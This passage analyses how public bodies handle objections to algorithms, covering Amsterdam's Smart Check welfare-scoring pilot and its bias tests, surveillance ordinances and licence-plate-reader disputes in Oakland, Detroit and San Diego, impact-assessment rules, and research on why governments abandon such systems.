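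In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Goelzer lists three objections. Members thought variables such as year of birth were discriminatory. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

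The developers acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But changing the variables could not meet the objection about democratic control, and it did little about proportionality, since the city would still score every applicant. The Participation Council took no further part. The other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all approved the project.

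### Proportionality in numbers

The Participation Council's letter put fraud at around 3% of applications. If that is right, 1,000 applications contain about 30 fraudulent ones, and the city would score 970 honest applicants to find them. City officials could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, so the important question is how many people face a check they did not need. With *N* applications, a flagging rate *f* and a precision *p* (the share of flagged applications that turn out to have a problem), the number of wrongful checks is

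*W = N × f × (1 − p)*

The table applies this to 1,000 applications. Only the caseworkers' flagging rate of 7% is a reported figure, and the table uses it as the rate among new applications. The other rates are assumptions, although a precision of 40% is consistent with Bodaar's statement that most investigations found nothing.

| | Flagged | Precision | Problems found | Wrongful checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
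| Caseworkers | 70 (reported rate) | 40% (assumed) | 28 | 42 |
| A model that works as hoped | 50 (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 30 | 20 |
| A model that flags more with the same precision | 100 (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 40 | 60 |

The city's case for Smart Check rests on the second row, in which the model finds slightly more problems than the caseworkers with fewer than half as many wrongful checks. In the third row, it also finds more problems than the caseworkers, but with 18 more wrongful checks. At the time of the letter, nobody knew which row would describe the finished model.

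The "problems" in the table include more than fraud. An application could also be investigation-worthy because the applicant had made a paperwork mistake or had asked for more money than they were entitled to. If the target were fraud alone, there would be only 30 fraudulent applications to find, so even a perfect model that flagged 70 applications would flag at least 40 people who had committed no fraud.

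Dutch law makes this distinction harder to draw. National rules treat every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's mid-2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. Amsterdam wanted to separate deliberate abuse from mistakes and to reduce fines.

The Participation Council's 3% figure may have included mistakes as well as fraud. If caseworkers flagged 7% of applicants and fewer than half of those had a problem, they found problems of any kind in less than 3.5% of applications. A fraud rate of 3% would then mean either that nearly every problem they found was fraud or that they missed a lot of fraud. It seems more likely that the figure covered irregularities in general, which is how Goelzer describes the objection. That would weaken the claim about fraud but not the argument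 about proportion, since for every 1,000 applicants the city would still be scoring about 970 with nothing wrong in their applications to find 30 with something wrong.

### The first bias test

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter, the developers ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

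The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those of Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Members had objected to discriminatory variables, but the model did not use nationality or gender. These differences presumably arose because other facts in an application differ between the groups.

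The city measured bias by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong (39.6%, against 33.3%), so a Dutch applicant under investigation could have used the same results to complain of bias.

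The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had problems and more to those whose applications did not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the association in the data between problems and facts common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

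The correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the other measure, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every such combination soon becomes impractical because the subgroups become too small to test.

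### The live pilot

City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought they were clearly "being informed" and not asked to vote. The Participation Council had objected to a lack of democratic control a year earlier.

During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had claimed in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check could select applications better than a staff member and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application had a problem barely changed, which is the pattern in the third row of the table.

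Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, because problems were much more common in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce flags, but this would not have explained why the bias had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people with children. The city said it had not checked for this.

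Goelzer gives a more favourable account of the city's final evaluation, in which Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the tool flagged more people with about the same precision, which would mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports published its underlying data, so its version is easier to check, but the data came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison of bias, although Guo and colleagues describe a human reviewing the same applications.

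"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's findings on bias. Suppose that the pilot wrongly flagged 100 people and that half of the applicants were women. A 22% difference would then mean about 55 women and 45 men. 100 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 300 wrongful flags, the same percentage difference would be much harder to attribute to chance. A pilot of 1,600 applications could therefore reveal a very large bias but not rule out a moderate one.

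### What stopped Smart Check

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city stop using the algorithm. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot."

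According to Goelzer, the reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Guo and colleagues that the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

Few systems could meet a requirement of certainty. The pilot was too small to provide certainty, and a model that is fair on one measure may be unfair on another. The requirement therefore favoured stopping unless the results were exceptionally clear. This was reasonable after the childcare scandal, but it depended on an official willing to apply the requirement when the project team wanted to continue.

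Politics also influenced the decision to stop. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes officials ending the project as political pressure grew. The evaluation went to a city council committee in February 2024. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the city council agreed with the alderman's decision not to extend or develop the system further.

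The Participation Council could only advise, and its advice alone did not stop Smart Check. The advice may have made the alderman more cautious, since he knew the city had gone ahead against welfare recipients' advice, but none of the published accounts shows this. If the pilot had found no sign of bias, the city would probably have continued, even though the objections about proportionality and privacy would have remained. Finding out how often such objections are decisive would require studying many dropped systems.

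The city abandoned the system after building it and using it on real applicants, so this was not a decision not to build. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping in March 2022 would have saved part of that money and spared the people the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. But if the projected savings had been real, Smart Check would have paid for itself in about three months, so a city that believed the projection had a reason to test the system.

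### Was the Participation Council heard?

Goelzer concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role in Smart Check's development. City staff explained a complicated system well enough for members to identify specific variables that might discriminate, and the developers then changed the model. Members had substantial influence compared with participants in many participatory AI projects, who influence only the interface.

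The Participation Council, however, had asked for the project to end, and the city treated its objections as suggestions for improving it. Van der Vliet was not surprised when the pilot failed, and told Guo and colleagues that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing it.

The city's account and van der Vliet's are compatible, because the Participation Council influenced the design but not the decision to proceed. The council could raise any issue, including whether the system should exist, but the city alone decided whether to proceed. In the terms used earlier, this was consultation, although the city made more use of the council's answers than it had to.

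De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that members feared another scandal. He may well have been right that they would never have agreed, since van der Vliet said much the same about their distrust. But members also made an argument about the number of people affected. Their emotions don't make that argument wrong, and the pilot gave it some support. If officials believed the council would always say no, they should have decided what a no would change before they asked.

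A group that rejects every version of a system can give little help in choosing between them, so the city could reasonably have sought that help elsewhere. The Participation Council was also a small group speaking for about 35,000 people, the number on welfare in Amsterdam by the end of 2024. Some of them might have welcomed a better selection method, particularly if investigators had already visited them for no good reason. A survey of recipients could have tested this.

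### Bias among caseworkers

While developing the model, the city also tested its caseworkers' choices for bias, which public bodies rarely do before they deploy such a system. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than other applicants. The model's results in the pilot were biased in the same directions. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers' choices.

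Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described the outcome as "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's criticisms also applied to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. This objection is strong against anyone who opposed Smart Check only because it was biased, but weaker against the Participation Council, whose members wanted fewer intrusions and more control over how the city used their data. Van der Vliet said the council's members had always maintained that the existing process discriminated.

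The comparison with caseworkers may also be the project's most useful result. If the city had stopped when the Participation Council asked it to, it might never have published evidence of bias in its own process. Officials could have tested the caseworkers for bias without building a model, but they had not done so before.

The city has been slow to follow this up. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. In the 2024 draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam planned another pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. An earlier draft has a note about possibly citing the Smart Check analysis there, but the later draft does not mention it. The letter was on a council committee's agenda in December 2024, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder Van Buren* (2024).

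Random checks would show how common problems are in each group, because they do not depend on whom a caseworker suspects. They could also test the Participation Council's figure of 3%. But if 3% is right, 200 random checks would find about six problems, too few to compare groups, and would put 194 people through a check they did not need. A larger study would add to the needless checks that Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

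### The city after Smart Check

In March 2025, Bodaar told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." Amsterdam still uses algorithms elsewhere. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used one since July 2025 to identify requests for tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. This tool is meant to identify people entitled to help, unlike Smart Check, which was meant to flag possible ineligibility. De Zwart had suggested going further and using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

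Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council before the final vote on Smart Check. The city's executive proposed this on 12 December 2023, within weeks of the alderman's announcement, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The official explanation, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), is that an evaluation found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of retaliation. For about a year afterwards, the city had no formal participation council and instead consulted organisations that represent recipients.

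The city council set up the replacement, an Advisory Council of six to 12 members, in January 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) bars former members of the Participation Council from joining. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those with direct experience of the Smart Check dispute. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened membership to people with relevant experience or expertise, with the aim of keeping at least six seats for recipients or their organisations.

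The new body can give advice without being asked, including on plans and projects, so it could object to a future Smart Check. When the executive asks for advice, members have six weeks to reply and can extend the deadline once by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but the ordinance does not require it to publish a reply or to pause a project in the meantime.

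## What official records and local laws do with objections

Amsterdam's Participation Council put its demand to stop Smart Check in a letter, which left a written record of it. Most objections reach decision-makers less directly. Suppose 20 claimants attend a meeting about the benefits office's plan to score claims, and 12 of them tell the office not to score anyone. The note-taker's form has headings only for accuracy, privacy and communication, so the note-taker enters the 12 remarks under accuracy. A manager reads the notes and tells the director that claimants are worried about mistakes. The office then reports to the city council only that it held a meeting and 20 people came. Nobody has lied, but the city council votes without knowing that most of the claimants at the meeting opposed the plan.

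Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". They draw on James Scott's argument that states simplify what they govern into standard categories that officials can administer. In their account, the trap needs three conditions. First, an agency can answer only for what it has recorded. Second, it chooses the categories for its records before anyone speaks, for instance in a purchasing notice or a reporting template. Third, the objections that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to deploy a system, do not fit those categories. Where all three hold, they argue, better facilitation cannot help, because the categories that would have to change were set before the workshop.

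### Twenty-two documents

The study covers eight documents about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, seven about facial recognition in Detroit and seven about the oversight of surveillance in Oakland, California. They date from 2014 to 2024 and include purchasing notices, evaluations, police policies, ordinances and meeting records. Pandey and Saxena coded each one in five categories:

- **Voice representation:** whether the public appears in quotations, paraphrases or statistics, or not at all.
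- **Input language:** the words for what people contributed, such as "feedback", "concerns" or "refusal".
- **Decision language:** the words officials use to justify a decision, such as "data-driven".
- **Structural position:** whether the public's views appear in the main analysis or in an appendix.
- **Absence markers:** what people said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion. They disagreed mostly about the boundary between input language and absence markers, and they did not report how often they agreed.

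### Allegheny: six meetings and no families

In August 2016, Allegheny County began using its tool to score families reported to the child-abuse hotline. In a 2019 FAQ, the county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority for the County throughout the project". It counted six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". The passage doesn't report what anyone said at the meetings.

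A separate evaluation lists the stakeholders as agency leaders and staff, caseworkers, supervisors, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records feed the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The county referred to the frontline staff and proxies it consulted as the community.

The meetings covered whether the tool would collect new data about families. Presenters explained that it used only data the county already owned. This is a reasonable answer to a question about privacy, but it would not satisfy a parent who objects to the county treating signs of poverty as signs of danger.

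The county's later reviews also left that objection aside. An outside ethics review judged the tool mainly on its accuracy, and an evaluation in 2024, eight years after the launch, measured accuracy and racial disparities. Disparities are worth measuring, but their causes are easy to mistake. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often reports went forward for investigation. Hotline workers cut this to 9% by considering each family's circumstances and allowing for the model's limitations. The 9% figure therefore partly reflects how well staff corrected the tool, and neither figure shows whether the county should score families at all.

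### Detroit: opposition on the record

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a vote of the city council. They used the software with Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups had spoken against the software at several hearings. On 29 September that year, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. James Tate, who voted for the extension, said victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available".

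Pandey and Saxena argue that the debate treated Petty's point about race and state power as one preference among several, which the wish for safety could then outweigh. Tate's answer does not address what Petty said, but he may have understood the point and disagreed with it, and victims of crime are also affected people. A short explanation of a vote cannot show whether a politician missed an argument or rejected it. A law requiring a written reply to Petty would have provided better evidence.

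After years of campaigning, Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a city council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. It exempts "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the city council can approve the use in closed session. Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted", predicted that repeated extensions would make the rule meaningless.

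The researchers treat this exhaustion as a harm in its own right. They argue that people lose some of their ability to act politically when officials repeatedly collect their testimony and give no real response. One organiser's statement cannot show how common this is, but it fits complaints from county workers and advocates outside Allegheny, who said that nobody had followed up after meetings about an algorithm.

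### How far the argument holds

Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases because they differed, so the cases can show how objections get lost but not how often. All three places are American and had organised opponents, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the argument anywhere else.

The evidence for Allegheny also lacks a community document. The method calls for one in each case, to compare with the official ones, but the published list for Allegheny contains only documents that the county produced or commissioned. The objection about poverty comes from research with families by Brown and colleagues, not from a record of the county's six meetings. Families may have objected at those meetings without anyone writing it down, or the county may not have invited them. The list of stakeholders makes the second more likely. If families were not invited, the remedy would be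 to include them, since better minutes would not capture objections from people who were absent.

The evidence about the Detroit vote comes from a report by the radio station WDET, whose journalist quoted Petty directly. The study does not include the official minutes, so it cannot show what they left out.

Some official records preserve demands to end a system. Minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2025) list many speakers who wanted the city to get rid of its automated licence plate recognition (ALPR) readers, supplied by Flock Safety, with entries such as "Stop using ALPR/Flock". Less than two months later, the city council voted to keep the readers. Better record-keeping would therefore solve only part of the problem.

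Pandey and Saxena say that a single case in which a good co-design method made a public body accountable, without any outside legal authority, would refute them, and they found none. This is a fair test of the claim that method alone is not enough, which the Scandinavian unions' experience also supports, but it does not test the claim about records.

### Decisions before the meeting

Objections can also come too late. Pandey and Saxena conclude that, before a workshop begins, old purchasing practices and power relations inside agencies have often determined what participation can achieve. They base this on interviews with agency staff by Kawakami and colleagues and a 2025 study of procurement by Johnson and colleagues. They also cite earlier research in which a public-sector director said that sharing power "feels a little foreign".

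PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by a campaign group in the dispute, recounts that about a decade ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department proposed them to collect data on traffic and parking. The police realised more than a year later that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes. Residents had had no chance to object to police use of the cameras because it was not part of the proposal. After a public campaign, the whole system was switched off in 2020.

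An agency may not need to buy a system to use it. Oakland's police have used Flock's license plate readers since 2024, but the California Highway Patrol owns them and has the contract with the company. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, the city's police operate them under a memorandum of understanding.

### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Oakland's rules are meant to bring in objections earlier, while officials are still deciding. The city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at its port. The commission then wrote the city's surveillance ordinance. City of Oakland (2017) records that the commission worked with city staff, discussed the draft at six monthly meetings and held a public hearing. The city council adopted the ordinance in 2018. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a law of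 this kind.

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure for a new surveillance technology:

1. City staff notify the commission's chair before they seek funds or proposals.
2. Staff write a use policy and an impact report. The report must describe the alternatives they considered, including any that involve no new technology, and explain why each is inadequate.
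3. The commission recommends that the city council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it takes more than 90 days, staff can proceed without its recommendation.
4. The city council holds a public hearing. It can approve the technology only after considering the recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
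5. Staff report every year on how they used the technology and what complaints they received. If the city council withdraws its finding, use must stop.

The second step puts the burden of proof on the police, as critics usually want. The police have to explain why alternatives to a camera would not be adequate, so a resident who opposes the camera does not have to design an alternative.

Anyone can sue the city to enforce the ordinance. A person the city has surveilled in violation of it can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The ordinance also bans some technologies outright, including facial recognition and software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The ban exempts software that only maps past crimes, so the police could still use a hotspot map like the one Haque and colleagues showed to people in Milwaukee.

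Oakland's emergency exception is narrower than Detroit's. Police must believe in good faith that they need the technology for an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, or the imminent loss of evidence about either. They must stop using it when the emergency ends, report to the commission, and return any newly acquired equipment within seven days unless the city council approves it or grants more time. A second exception covers events that attract 10,000 people or more. The commission reviews all such uses only afterwards. According to minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, its chair, Brian Hofer, disputed that one police drone flight had met the emergency standard. Another member pointed out that officers had been carrying out arrest warrants in an operation planned in advance.

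Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escapes the trap. They compare the grammar of two sentences, one in which Allegheny County described engagement as something it had done, and one in Oakland's ordinance that makes review a condition the city council must meet. They attribute Oakland's partial escape to the fact that the power to refuse existed before any particular meeting, a body outside the agency conducts the review, the agency bears the burden of proof, and the review is repeated every year.

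The commission has less power than this description suggests, because it only makes recommendations and the city council makes the binding decision. It is independent of the police but not of the city, since under the original proposal, according to the City of Oakland, the mayor would appoint its nine members and the city council would approve them. The members are volunteers without full-time staff. In a 2021 lawsuit, the organisation Secure Justice alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

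Pandey and Saxena respond that in Oakland the trap has moved from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they comply with the law. That may describe Oakland well, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the theory fits both cities that ignore objections and cities that must consider them, it is unclear what result would count against it.

### When Oakland's commission said no

A dispute in late 2025 showed what the procedure can and cannot do. The highway patrol's contract with Flock was ending, and Oakland's police wanted their own two-year, $2.25 million contract. It would cover the 290 existing plate readers, 40 new cameras that operators can turn and zoom, and access to video that residents and businesses chose to share. Flock would keep the data for 30 days in one searchable database.

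Critics feared that federal agencies would use the database to find immigrants, or people who had travelled to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care. State and city law forbid Oakland's police from sharing plate data with federal agencies, but the police share it with about 80 other California agencies. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza acknowledged that a highway patrol officer had unlawfully used the data to answer a federal request.

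The police said that carjackings had fallen from 40 a month to 24 since the Flock readers arrived. Homicides also fell, from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025. These comparisons cannot separate the cameras' effect from other changes, and Local News Matters points to a violence-prevention programme, Ceasefire, that may also have contributed. The police had only 509 officers available for duty, while a study for the city had recommended 877.

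In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal. Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, then resigned, citing what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at the commission and the city council. Two of the nine seats were already vacant in September, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

More than 100 people signed up to speak when the Oakland City Council's Public Safety Committee considered a proposed plate reader contract on 18 November, and most of them opposed it. The committee split 2–2, and Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie would keep the proposal from going to the full council. But another committee put it on the full council's agenda, which surprised many people, according to Piedmont Exedra. The council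 approved the contract 7–1 on 16 December, after hearing from 145 speakers.

The objections changed the terms of the contract. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, and Charlene Wang, who had voted yes, proposed amendments that tightened the limits on sharing data outside the state and required five independent audits. Brown then voted for the contract. Amsterdam's developers had responded similarly, removing variables from a model that the Participation Council wanted them to abandon.

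Every safeguard that Pandey and Saxena credit to Oakland was in place in December 2025. They gave opponents time, information and two public hearings, but could not give them a majority. Affected people also disagreed with one another. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told the city council that the cameras protected immigrant businesses from robbery and that nobody had been deported from Oakland because of them. Alberto Parra, another resident, said people should not have to fear driving to work, church or school. The ordinance requires the city council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, but it does not specify whose costs should count most or require members to explain why they disagree with the commission.

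Eight months after the vote, the city had still not signed the contract. The writer of the Oakland Observer, who covers city council meetings, confirmed this with the police and said in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) that nobody seemed to know why. One guess was that the city was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit. The police were probably still using the existing readers through the highway patrol, but did not have the additions they had called necessary. By August 2026, the commission's rejection and the council's approval had made little practical difference.

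The annual review continued. The police reported about 638 million license plate reads for 2025. Draft minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) show that members reviewed the report at a June meeting where five people voted.

### San Diego: the same advice, a year apart

San Diego's campaign against the first streetlight cameras brought together civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups, and later led to a surveillance ordinance. Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) explains that the city council and a Privacy Advisory Board must recertify surveillance technologies every year. By then the police had a new system of 500 streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers.

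In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police had made a list of changes. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) also stated that both Flock and the police were breaking the ordinance. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), but considering a recommendation did not commit them to acting on it. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that the council voted 5–3 on 9 December to keep the readers, after nearly six hours of comment and debate. Most of the hundreds of speakers had opposed them. The yearly check was slow to start, as this was the council's first vote on the technology since the ordinance had passed more than three years earlier.

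Less than a year later, the city council reversed itself. In October 2026, a committee unanimously advanced a proposal to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). On 16 November, the full council voted 7–0 to end the use of Flock, with two members absent. If the council's membership had not changed, at least three of the five members who had voted to keep the readers now voted to end their use. Police officers lost access by noon the next day, except for two administrators closing down the system. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have switched off such a network.

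The ordinance helped by bringing the license plate readers to a public vote, and in December 2025 the city council had agreed to reconsider their funding after the next annual review. But the rules were the same for both votes, so the ordinance alone does not explain the change. PANA attributes it to a larger public outcry, fear of the federal immigration crackdown, distrust of the police and a national campaign against Flock. The coalition had also stayed together since the first dispute, much as the Scandinavian unions outlasted any one design project.

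After a vote to stop using a system, someone may still need to check that it has been shut down. City of Berkeley (2026) reports that Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, after the police department had ordered it shut down. The department learned of this from a member of the public.

### Duties to assess a system

Other governments rely on impact assessments, in which an agency examines the likely effects of a system before using it. The table compares three impact assessment rules with Oakland's ordinance.

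| Rule | Must officials hear affected people? | Do they owe a reply to objections? | Who can stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance (2021 text) | Yes, at a public hearing | No, but the city council must consider the commission's advice | The city council, before purchase or at the annual review; a court, if the city breaks the ordinance |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act (2024 text) | No | No | The public body itself; regulators, if the system breaks the law |
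| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019, later revised) | No general duty | No, although people can get an explanation of a decision about them | The department; the Treasury Board must approve systems with the greatest impact |
| US federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI (April 2025) | Agencies are to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate | No | The agency, which must stop high-impact uses that fall short of minimum practices |

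Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to public bodies that want to use high-risk AI, such as systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and then notify a regulator. A recital, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duty, suggests involving representatives of the affected groups where appropriate. EU institutions have moved to postpone the article's original start date of August 2026.

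Canada's directive requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire, and their score determines which safeguards they need. The questionnaire asks whether the department has consulted people inside and outside government, and treats consultation as reducing risk. A department could therefore get credit for holding meetings at which everyone opposed the system, much as Allegheny County counted its six meetings.

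The American memorandum replaced a 2024 memorandum that required agencies to consult affected communities about systems that affect people's rights. Both applied only to federal agencies, so neither gave a parent in Allegheny County a right to be heard about the screening tool.

Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk under the EU's rules. An Article 27 assessment would have required the city to record which groups the model might harm, including migrants and women, before the pilot began. It would not have required the city to consult the Participation Council, which Amsterdam did anyway, or to answer the council's demand to stop.

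## Why public bodies drop algorithms

None of these rules requires officials to drop a system when affected people object. Public bodies drop systems anyway, and several research teams have collected cases to find out why. Their counts combine non-development with abandonment, a decision to stop building or using a system. They also give some idea of how often affected people influenced the decision and whether officials had invited them to speak.

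### The reasons on record

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, listed 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. Thirty-three of the systems were in North America, 21 in Europe (including 10 in the UK) and seven in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were for policing or the courts, and 12 were for welfare and benefits.

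Public bodies had already put 31 of the systems into use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, imposed before any known use. Officials stopped nine systems after a pilot and only three during development.

The most common reason, in 31 cases, was officials' doubt about whether the system worked. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26 decisions, critical journalism to 24, legal action to 19, and officials' own concerns about privacy or bias to 13. Public bodies dropped most systems for several reasons (147 in total for 61 systems), so the totals cannot show which one was decisive. In Los Angeles, for example, protest, an official review and doubts about effectiveness all preceded the end of two predictive policing programs. A community coalition researched the programs, organised residents against them and called for the review.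 The police department's inspector general then found a range of problems, and the police stopped using one program in 2019 and the other in 2020.

The list has no category for people the public body had invited to take part. In Boston, school officials used an algorithm to redesign bus routes so that pick-up times would be fairer across the city. They had not involved the public from the start, and the new times surprised parents. After protests, officials dropped the routes and began working with parents on new schedules. This participation resulted from the protests and came too late to cause the cancellation.

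Redden and colleagues recommend that public engagement include the option of refusing a system, and they cite city bans on facial recognition as examples of this already happening. But elected councils passed those bans after years of campaigning. The bans show that a city can refuse a technology, but they don't show that it would accept a refusal from people it has consulted.

### How campaigns unfold

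Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms from news reports, court documents and social media. The targets included commercial chatbots and hiring tools as well as public systems. The researchers found six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. These phases can overlap, repeat or be missing.

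Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot began in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a paper about it. Students there requested public records and found no meaningful consultation with the neighbourhoods under surveillance. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the students formed a coalition and spread their criticism through online teach-ins and a petition with 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot had ended. That September the city council voted to ban predictive policing permanently.

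The last phase, death, covers what happens to people after an organisation stops using a system. Most organisations did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home-care hours an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

Of the 40 campaigns, 24 ended in abandonment. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct them, so the 60% is not a success rate for campaigns in general. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it.

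Campaigns got companies to drop consumer products sooner than they got governments to drop systems that score people, partly because the people scored often didn't know about the system. News coverage helped campaigns succeed faster. Oregon's human services department, for example, decided to stop using a child-welfare screening tool within weeks of an Associated Press story about similar tools. Systems that other procedures depended on were harder to remove, and court cases took years.

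In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. Their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, so the lawyers argued that their clients had no fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but after 14 years of dispute the state had still not fully implemented it, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026).

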